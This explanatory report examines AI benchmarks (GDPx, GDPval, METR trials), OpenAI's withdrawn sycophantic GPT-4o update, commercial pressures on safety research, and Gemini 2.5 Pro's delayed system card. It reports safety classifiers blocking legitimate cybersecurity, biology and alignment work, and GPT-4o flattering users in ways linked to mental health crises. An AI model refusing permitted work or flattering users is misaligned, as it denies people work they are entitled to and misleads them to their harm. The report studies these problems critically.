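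At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (10.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (9.6%). Tamindir reports that all models scored zero in law and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

The 12% scored by Opus 5.5, the best model, is an average over eleven fields, some of which may give partial credit, so it's not quite accurate to say the model completed 12% of the work, as both news reports do. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in finance and law, its average in the other nine fields was 14.7%. The small number of tasks also makes the ranking uncertain. Opus 5.5 led Carbon by only 1.1 percentage points, and if every task were pass or fail, a score of 12% on 206 tasks would have a standard error of 1.3 to 2.3 points, depending on how similar the results of the three attempts at each task were.

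The 12% figure was out of date within weeks. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, double OpenAI's best score from less than a month earlier, and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the low scores come from refusals rather than mistakes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have safety classifiers, programs that block potentially dangerous requests, which sometimes stopped work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first at launch, according to Tamindir. Kan and colleagues rightly consider both rankings defensible. A biologist gets no benefit from a model's ability when a classifier blocks the request, but someone estimating what models can do would want to exclude refusals.

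### Who benefits from a hard test

SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and AI, and GDPx promotes that business. The firm also has ties to companies whose models it ranks. It advertises on the website of InferenceX, another of its benchmarks, that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft trust its data. None of this shows that it favoured a particular company, and the leading model on GDPx changed from Anthropic's to OpenAI's within a month.

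The suppliers of the tasks have a more direct interest. Tamindir describes them as start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Their products include simulated workplaces in which a model learns by trial and error. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) analysed the market for these products for SemiAnalysis in January. A benchmark on which every model fails at legal work is good advertising for a company that sells legal training tasks. In nine of the eleven fields, a single supplier provided all the tasks, so the scores in those fields depend on that supplier's idea of the job.

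SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. This gives some protection against faulty tasks, but almost every model scored zero, and faulty tasks would produce the same result, as the audits of the SWE-bench tests showed. Having qualified lawyers and financial analysts attempt the same tasks within eight hours would help distinguish hard tasks from unfair ones.

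Kan and colleagues also defended the benchmark by saying that its ranking matched their own impressions of the models. Three weeks later, many users on social media preferred Google's new Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra, although Gemini 4 Neon scored only 10.1% on the benchmark. Kan and colleagues replied that most of these users weren't working on hard enough problems to notice the difference. They may be right, but if impressions count as evidence when they agree with the benchmark, they should also count when they disagree. Kan and colleagues also called OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with", which affects how useful they are even if they are the most capable.

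### Why the two tests disagree

The most important difference between GDPval and GDPx is who gathers the information. The band's sound technician would normally have to ask the musicians what they need, remember that the drummer also sings, and notice if last year's plan was wrong. In GDPval, a professional has already done this and written down the answers, so the model only has to turn them into a good document. In GDPx's finance tasks, the model has to find the right information among 2,000 unsorted files, and it fails if it writes an excellent report from the wrong spreadsheet.

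AA-Briefcase, another benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, supports this explanation. Models carry out projects that would take several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

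Grading also explains part of the gap. GDPval judges pick the better of two pieces of work, so a model can win with a flawed document if the professional's has worse flaws. By default, GDPx's finance and legal tasks give credit only if everything is right. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 on only 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰), although its work would usually be nearly complete. Whether nearly complete work is useful depends on how easily someone can find the missing part.

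The tasks also differ in how their makers chose them. For GDPx, Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best current models would usually fail, because a test that models already do well on can't show much further progress. GDPx is therefore good for telling strong models apart but a poor guide to the share of ordinary office work they can do. A model that scores 12% on it might still handle most of a small company's correspondence.

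If the two benchmarks measured the same ability at different levels of difficulty, they should still rank models in a similar order. Eight models appear both among the top fifteen entries of the GDPval table from Artificial Analysis and in SemiAnalysis's published results:

| Model | GDPval-AA rating | GDPx score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 12.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | 9.0% |
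| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | 8.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 16.4% |
| Muse Wonder | 1770 | 6.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 1746 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | 10.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, and leaving out Gemini 4 Carbon alone would raise it to 0.64. The correlation would probably be higher across a wider range of models, since all of these are strong. Still, a buyer choosing among the leading models would get different advice from the two tests. No OpenAI model is among the top fifteen GDPval entries, although GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx. (It had been out for only nine days when Artificial Analysis published these ratings.)

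The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025 and reported that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This is probably so far below GDPval's 47.6% because the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects and a stricter standard. The two results came only a month apart, so progress between them can't explain the difference.

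Brand and Burnham (2026) review the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that a model could do the whole job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that much of a job happens between tasks, for example in meetings or in building a client's trust.

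### METR's trials with and without AI

Other studies measure what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. The best-known such experiment is METR's 2025 trial, in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools such as the code editor Cursor. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

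One participant, who described the study on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, which tries to reproduce most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. That account gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% for the slowdown, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers was fairly strong, but the size of the effect was uncertain. The same people worked both with and without AI, as randomly assigned, so the result is hard to dismiss as a difference between enthusiasts and sceptics. The result may not apply to beginners or to programmers working on unfamiliar code, who have more to gain from an assistant's explanations.

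The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools date from early 2025. But it came while scores on coding benchmarks were rising quickly, and it showed that a programmer's feeling of having saved time is poor evidence of time saved. The same problem affects any survey that only asks people whether AI makes them more productive.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but a slowdown is still possible because both intervals include one.

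METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most.

A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six. The average saving is 27%. If the developer holds back the four tasks because doing them by hand would be tedious, the experiment includes only the other six and measures a saving of 5%. Randomly assigning those six can't correct for the four that were never in the trial.

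Two other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers had begun to run several AI agents at once, and it is unclear how to count the time they spent on each task. If a developer supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, each task could count as either an hour or 20 minutes.

Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is plausible, and the refusals suggest that these developers found the tools valuable. But the first trial showed that developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up, and people may also dislike working without AI because it makes the work less tiring rather than faster.

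### One company's attempt to double output

Company records avoid the problem of refusals, since nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose management had told them to use AI to double their output. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, and total volume rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The lower figure is probably per developer, because 3.1 is about 1.5 times 2.09 and the number of people reviewing code also grew by a factor of 1.5.

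By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the shares and the volumes refer to the same periods, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, and later about 211 of every 310. On that assumption, each reviewer was checking about 60% more pull requests than before, and for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the number that no person had reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

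A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests were accepted as often as others. The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, so this was not simply because better programmers used AI more. However, AI-written changes were about 56% larger than others, received about 9% more human comments and took about 22% longer from start to finish.

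The acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some acceptances did not reflect a person's judgement. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, who did not become faster. That may have been sensible for minor changes, but whether it was safe for the rest depends on how many faults later reached customers.

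The study also covers only one company, and the order to double output makes its main figure hard to interpret. Other changes at the company during the same period could have contributed to the rise. If management judged developers by the number of pull requests, developers also had a reason to split one piece of work into two, which is the same problem Goodhart's law describes with benchmarks.

### Much more code, slightly more software

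*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens after code is written. It combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of when they used AI. Its method, a matched event study, pairs each developer who starts using an AI tool with similar developers who have not, and compares how their output changes from then on.

The study compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, an interactive agent edits code in conversation with the programmer, and an autonomous agent carries out a whole task by itself. The number of commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents.

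The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. The number of releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, rose by only about 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the steps that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works.

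The study didn't assign tools at random, so it can't fully separate a tool's effect from the reasons developers adopted it. A developer may start paying for an AI agent because a busy project is about to begin, and would then have made more commits anyway. Matching developers on past activity doesn't account for such plans, which would exaggerate the measured effect on commits and possibly on releases. Commits also vary in size, and an agent may commit its work more often than a person does.

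The additional software may still have been valuable despite the finding on app use. People have limited time for apps, so a better app often takes users from a worse one without changing total use. Many programs, such as a script that a company writes for its accounts department, also never reach a marketplace.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on planning, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and changes nothing else, coding takes 12.9 hours and the whole release takes 76.9. The team can then finish 130 releases in the time it previously needed for 100.

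In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, total output rises by the factor

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law. If coding is 36% of the work (p = 0.36) and becomes 2.8 times as fast (s = 2.8), the work as a whole becomes 1.30 times as fast. The 36% was chosen to match the 30% rise in releases, not measured. The 2.8 comes from treating a 180% increase in commits as an equal increase in coding speed, which may overstate the speedup.

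By the same formula, further progress in coding alone would bring little. If coding took no time at all, a release would still need 64 hours, so output would rise by 56% at most. The team could get the same gain with coding still at 12.9 hours by cutting the other work by a fifth, from 64 hours to about 51. A model better at reviewing code or asking the right questions could therefore be worth more to this team than one with a higher coding score.

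This illustration assumes that programmers can spend the time they save on the other steps. Demirer and colleagues instead estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that AI and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25, so if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

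Economists often describe such a case with a formula in which output rises by the factor

(a × x⁻³ + 1 − a)^(−1/3)

Here x is the factor by which the AI-assisted part grows, a is that part's initial weight in production, and the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If human effort on the other steps stays the same and a is about 57%, output rises 30% when x = 2.8. Even an unlimited supply of code would then raise output by only 32%. Further gains therefore depend heavily on whether programmers can move into the remaining human work, and two companies with the same model could benefit quite differently.

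### Testing whether a score predicts usefulness

The studies of programmers measure the effect of using AI, but not whether a model with a higher benchmark score has a larger effect. Demirer and colleagues come closest. They found that each generation of tools increased the number of commits further. Benchmark scores rose over the same years, but the tools also changed from suggesting lines to carrying out whole tasks. A better model in the old autocomplete product might have made much less difference. METR's review of SWE-bench patches connected scores with maintainers' decisions but did not measure how much time the patches saved.

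Brand and Burnham reasonably expect scores and usefulness to rise together, but that expectation isn't a test of the link either. Showing that both have risen since 2024 wouldn't be enough, because almost everything about AI products has improved since then. A useful test would compare a fair number of models released at about the same time, to see whether those with higher scores also save more work. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.6 between score and time saved would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

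A large company could run an experiment on a narrower question, whether its programmers finish work faster with one model than with another. It would randomly assign one of two models to each task, in the same software and without telling the programmers which, and record how long the task took, including checking and corrections, until a colleague accepted the result. Nobody would have to work without AI, which was the main reason developers gave for refusing to take part in METR's trial. The company could also count the faults that appeared in the following months, in case one model's work was accepted quickly but needed more repairs later.

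Such an experiment would have to be fairly large, because programming tasks vary so much in how long they take. METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, measured the effect of AI to within about 19 percentage points either way. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so a margin of 5 points would require about 3,500 tasks if they varied as much as METR's. A company with 802 developers would need four or five tasks from each.

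## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the effect of commercial incentives on research

Finding out which model people like is quicker than finding out which one saves them time, but user approval can mislead a company much as a benchmark can. In April 2025 OpenAI relied partly on users' preferences when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People in a trial liked the new version, but after its release it flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

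### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

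A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

This is true whenever w is more than one third, so the training favours candour at a weight of 30% and flattery at 40%. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but when a user asked the updated ChatGPT about such a café, it replied that the idea "has potential".

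Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured flattery specifically, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

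Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less forgiving account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but in that case the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests. Four employees also said that users in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version daily, a measure that had become important to ChatGPT's managers.

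### The withdrawal and the promises

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users try models before release and offer a choice of personalities.

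In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI went further and promised to block a launch over faults such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The promise to let testers' judgement block a launch addresses the actual mistake. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target than a quick thumbs-up, but it still measures approval. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

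### From scores to research priorities

Critics see such decisions as part of a pattern. They argue that high scores and rankings bring a company press coverage, customers and investment, so its managers reward work that raises them. Researchers then choose that work and give less attention to qualities that are hard to measure. Each step in this argument has some support, though the evidence often concerns user numbers rather than benchmark scores.

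Quartz's *The AI benchmark race has a winner. It just isn't you* asserts that coverage and funding follow the leaderboards, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since companies put scores at the centre of their launch announcements. Growth in customers or investment can't prove it, however, because a company with a better model would tend to have both higher scores and more customers. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Search Engine Journal reports that he asked for better personalisation, speed and reliability, and for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions. He did not ask for higher scores, though the benchmark results may have prompted the declaration.

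There is better evidence about what managers reward, such as the April decision. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the December code red also delayed work on autonomous agents and advertising. Advertising would have brought in money, so OpenAI apparently put competing with Google ahead of immediate income.

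OpenAI's managers have also accepted some commercial cost. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold, and by mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he later wanted "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had contributed to the problems with the GPT-4o update in April.

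It is harder to show that researchers choose their topics for these reasons, and the incentives do not all favor the same work. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that early versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices between two answers, showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. A team told to attract more daily users would therefore do quite different work from a team told to win at mathematics.

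The lack of a sycophancy test supports the claim of neglect, but not the explanation that such qualities are too hard to measure. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI knew about the problem and could have measured it, but had not made the measurement a condition of release.

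### What company researchers publish about safety

Published papers give a broader but indirect view of research priorities. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

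Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team credited each institution with its share. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. This adjustment leaves 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

By this count, safety made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities', so companies did not neglect safety as a whole. But company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

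The team also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest eight high-risk uses or problems. It found 67 company papers, or 4%, and 217 university papers, or 6%. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers. Dividing the count for each area by the same totals gives a more detailed comparison:

| Area | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
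|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

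The companies lag behind universities mainly in research on medicine and misinformation. They published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Very few papers dealt with the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update, but universities neglected it just as much, so commercial pressure can't fully explain the neglect.

The keyword search also missed relevant work. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but not if it mentioned only patients or diagnosis. The team also excluded system cards. Companies may study problems without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggest that the company may be withholding papers from competitors. They note that companies also have legal reasons not to disclose harm from their products.

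Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps in research on both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. A researcher who holds that view would work on alignment even without commercial pressure, so counting papers can't separate the two causes. The data end a month before the GPT-4o update, so they don't show whether that episode changed anyone's priorities.

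### Who pays for the tests

Developers also pay some of the organisations that test their models. Arena, the voting site where Meta had entered its customised Llama 4, launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025 that sells analyses of users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 the service's annualised revenue was $100 million, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this income is less secure than subscriptions would be.

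Arena therefore depends on customers that include companies whose models it ranks. LMArena's *New Product*, which announced the service, responded to this concern by promising to evaluate every model by the same method without preferential treatment, keep the leaderboard free, and reserve a sizeable share of comparisons for publicly available and open-source models. The last promise partly addresses Singh and colleagues' complaint about unequal access to data. Nobody has shown that a payment changed a model's rank.

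Equal treatment doesn't remove the problem, though, because Arena sells developers analysis of the same voter preferences that determine its leaderboard. Anastasios Angelopoulos, its chief executive, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for training models. A developer that buys more of this analysis can fit its next model more closely to voters' tastes, even if Arena counts every vote honestly.

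OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was less visible. Epoch AI, a research group, announced the benchmark in November 2024. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced on 20 December that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper the same day. Most people learned of it only in January, from the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

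Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

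Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the LessWrong thread and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but that it had not done so consistently. It promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and their access to data from the start. It defended taking the money, saying that it had approached several possible funders and that such problems are expensive to make. A commenter in the thread estimated the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million.

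According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. That agreement would still have let OpenAI use them to choose between versions of a model. People in the online discussion quoted a broader statement from OpenAI that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 withheld problems.

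A test of 50 problems can catch a large exaggeration but not a small one. A model that could solve only 2% would probably get one right, instead of the twelve or thirteen expected from a model that scores 25%. But a score of 25% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so an inflation of five points could easily be due to chance. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Epoch's arrangement fell short of that, because OpenAI would still get the problem statements and could in principle have someone work out the answers.

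### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

Customers can push developers in a better direction than leaderboards do. A business that pays for a model can cancel if the model doesn't improve its work, whatever the launch announcement promised. The analyst Evans (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026, and notes that AI agents for programming now work. Scores alone can hardly explain this growth, since competitors had high scores too. Meta's experience with Llama 4 also suggests that buyers correct misleading scores, because the model's high Arena rating mostly embarrassed the company once people tried the downloadable version.

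Revenue is still an imperfect measure of usefulness, because it depends on prices and buyers can misjudge what they are getting. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had made them faster. Revenue also gives more weight to people with more money. Karen Panetta, an engineer at Tufts University, told Quartz that much of the technology for robotic companions for people with Alzheimer's disease already exists, but investors see a clearer return in factories.

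The GPT-4o case suggests that users can get obvious flattery corrected but may let milder flattery pass. They noticed the crude flattery of the April version within two days, complained, and got it withdrawn. The milder flattery of the March version drew less protest, and ChatGPT went on agreeing too readily with some people through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But someone who believes a flattering chatbot is unlikely to recognise the harm, and may use it more.

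OpenAI and MIT had already found reason to doubt that heavier use of ChatGPT means greater benefit. In late 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, daily use could rise while users' wellbeing declines.

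Rare harms also barely change the averages that companies use to choose between versions. After the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them. If a new version raised that number by half, to ten or eleven, the company could not tell the increase from chance. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would affect another 280,000 people.

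Other harms fall on people who are not customers, such as the targets of misinformation or artists whose work a model imitates. The counts by Strauss and colleagues partly fit this idea. Companies published most about accuracy, which paying users notice, and much less about misinformation and copyright. But they also published little about medicine and finance, where they have paying customers, so the pattern is weak.

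Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm that its customers overlook. In spring 2025, Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against developers, and by that November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and much of the evidence is in conversation logs and internal test results that only the company can see.

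## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model available before its system card

A system card makes some internal test results public, but it can't help a model's first users if it appears weeks after launch. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first card on 16 April. That card gave no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Google added them on 28 April, almost five weeks after the launch. Critics accused the company of breaking promises to governments. Google had promised to publish such reports, but the promises did not set a deadline.

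### From the launch to the open letter

Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced in *Gemini 2.5* that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" and had entered Chatbot Arena's leaderboard in first place. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that week that the announcement did not mention safety.

Google called this version "experimental" and gave it first to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. The following weekend it opened the model to everyone, with tighter usage limits for people who didn't pay, according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*. TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

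On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an experimental release. Google published the first card two weeks later and a fuller version on 28 April. A longer technical report followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

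The open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK and signed by about 60 British parliamentarians, came out on 29 August. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, now lists 63 signatories: 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 current or former members of the House of Lords, and 27 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and disclose which outside bodies test each model and when.

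The letter is slightly unfair to Google. It describes a "minimal" card that appeared a month after launch, although the first card came out 22 days after launch, and it doesn't mention the dangerous-capability results that Google had published in April. The letter correctly says that neither version of the card named any outside tester.

### What the two cards contained

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages. Its most detailed part is a table comparing the model with five rivals on twelve benchmarks. The notes to the table are good by the standards of launch announcements. They explain, for example, that on SWE-bench Verified Google's harness produced several attempts and the model chose among them.

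Google was much less specific about safety. It described the kinds of tests it had run and gave results for five automated ones, but only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text violations of its content rules had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. In the card, Google also listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, but gave no results and promised a separate report on them "soon".

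Google later recalculated the five results with what it called "new and improved evaluations". The version of the card that Google dated 9 May gives these new figures for the same March model:

| Automated test (change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points) | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of content rules, text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Violations of content rules, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
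| Violations of content rules, images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

In the new figures, the improvement on images nearly disappeared, and the improvement in following instructions shrank by two thirds. Google warned that the old and new figures were not directly comparable, and better tests are a good reason to revise a result. But the first card included no error margins or other indication of how much its figures depended on the test.

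The fuller card covers four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; and deception by the model. For each, Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets a lower alert threshold to give early warning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that future models might reach the critical level, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google also found that the model gave accurate and detailed technical information about weapons but could not consistently get a user past the most difficult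 steps.

These results are useful, and a company that wanted to hide bad news would probably not have published the cyber alert. But Google reported only its own evaluations on weapons. It did not run open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks itself, though it said its outside testers covered chemistry. Readers therefore did not get results from the people who had examined that risk most closely, or learn who they were.

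### Had Google finished its tests before the launch?

When the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before release and perhaps still had not. He also considered that Google might have the results but be holding them back until the model's full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

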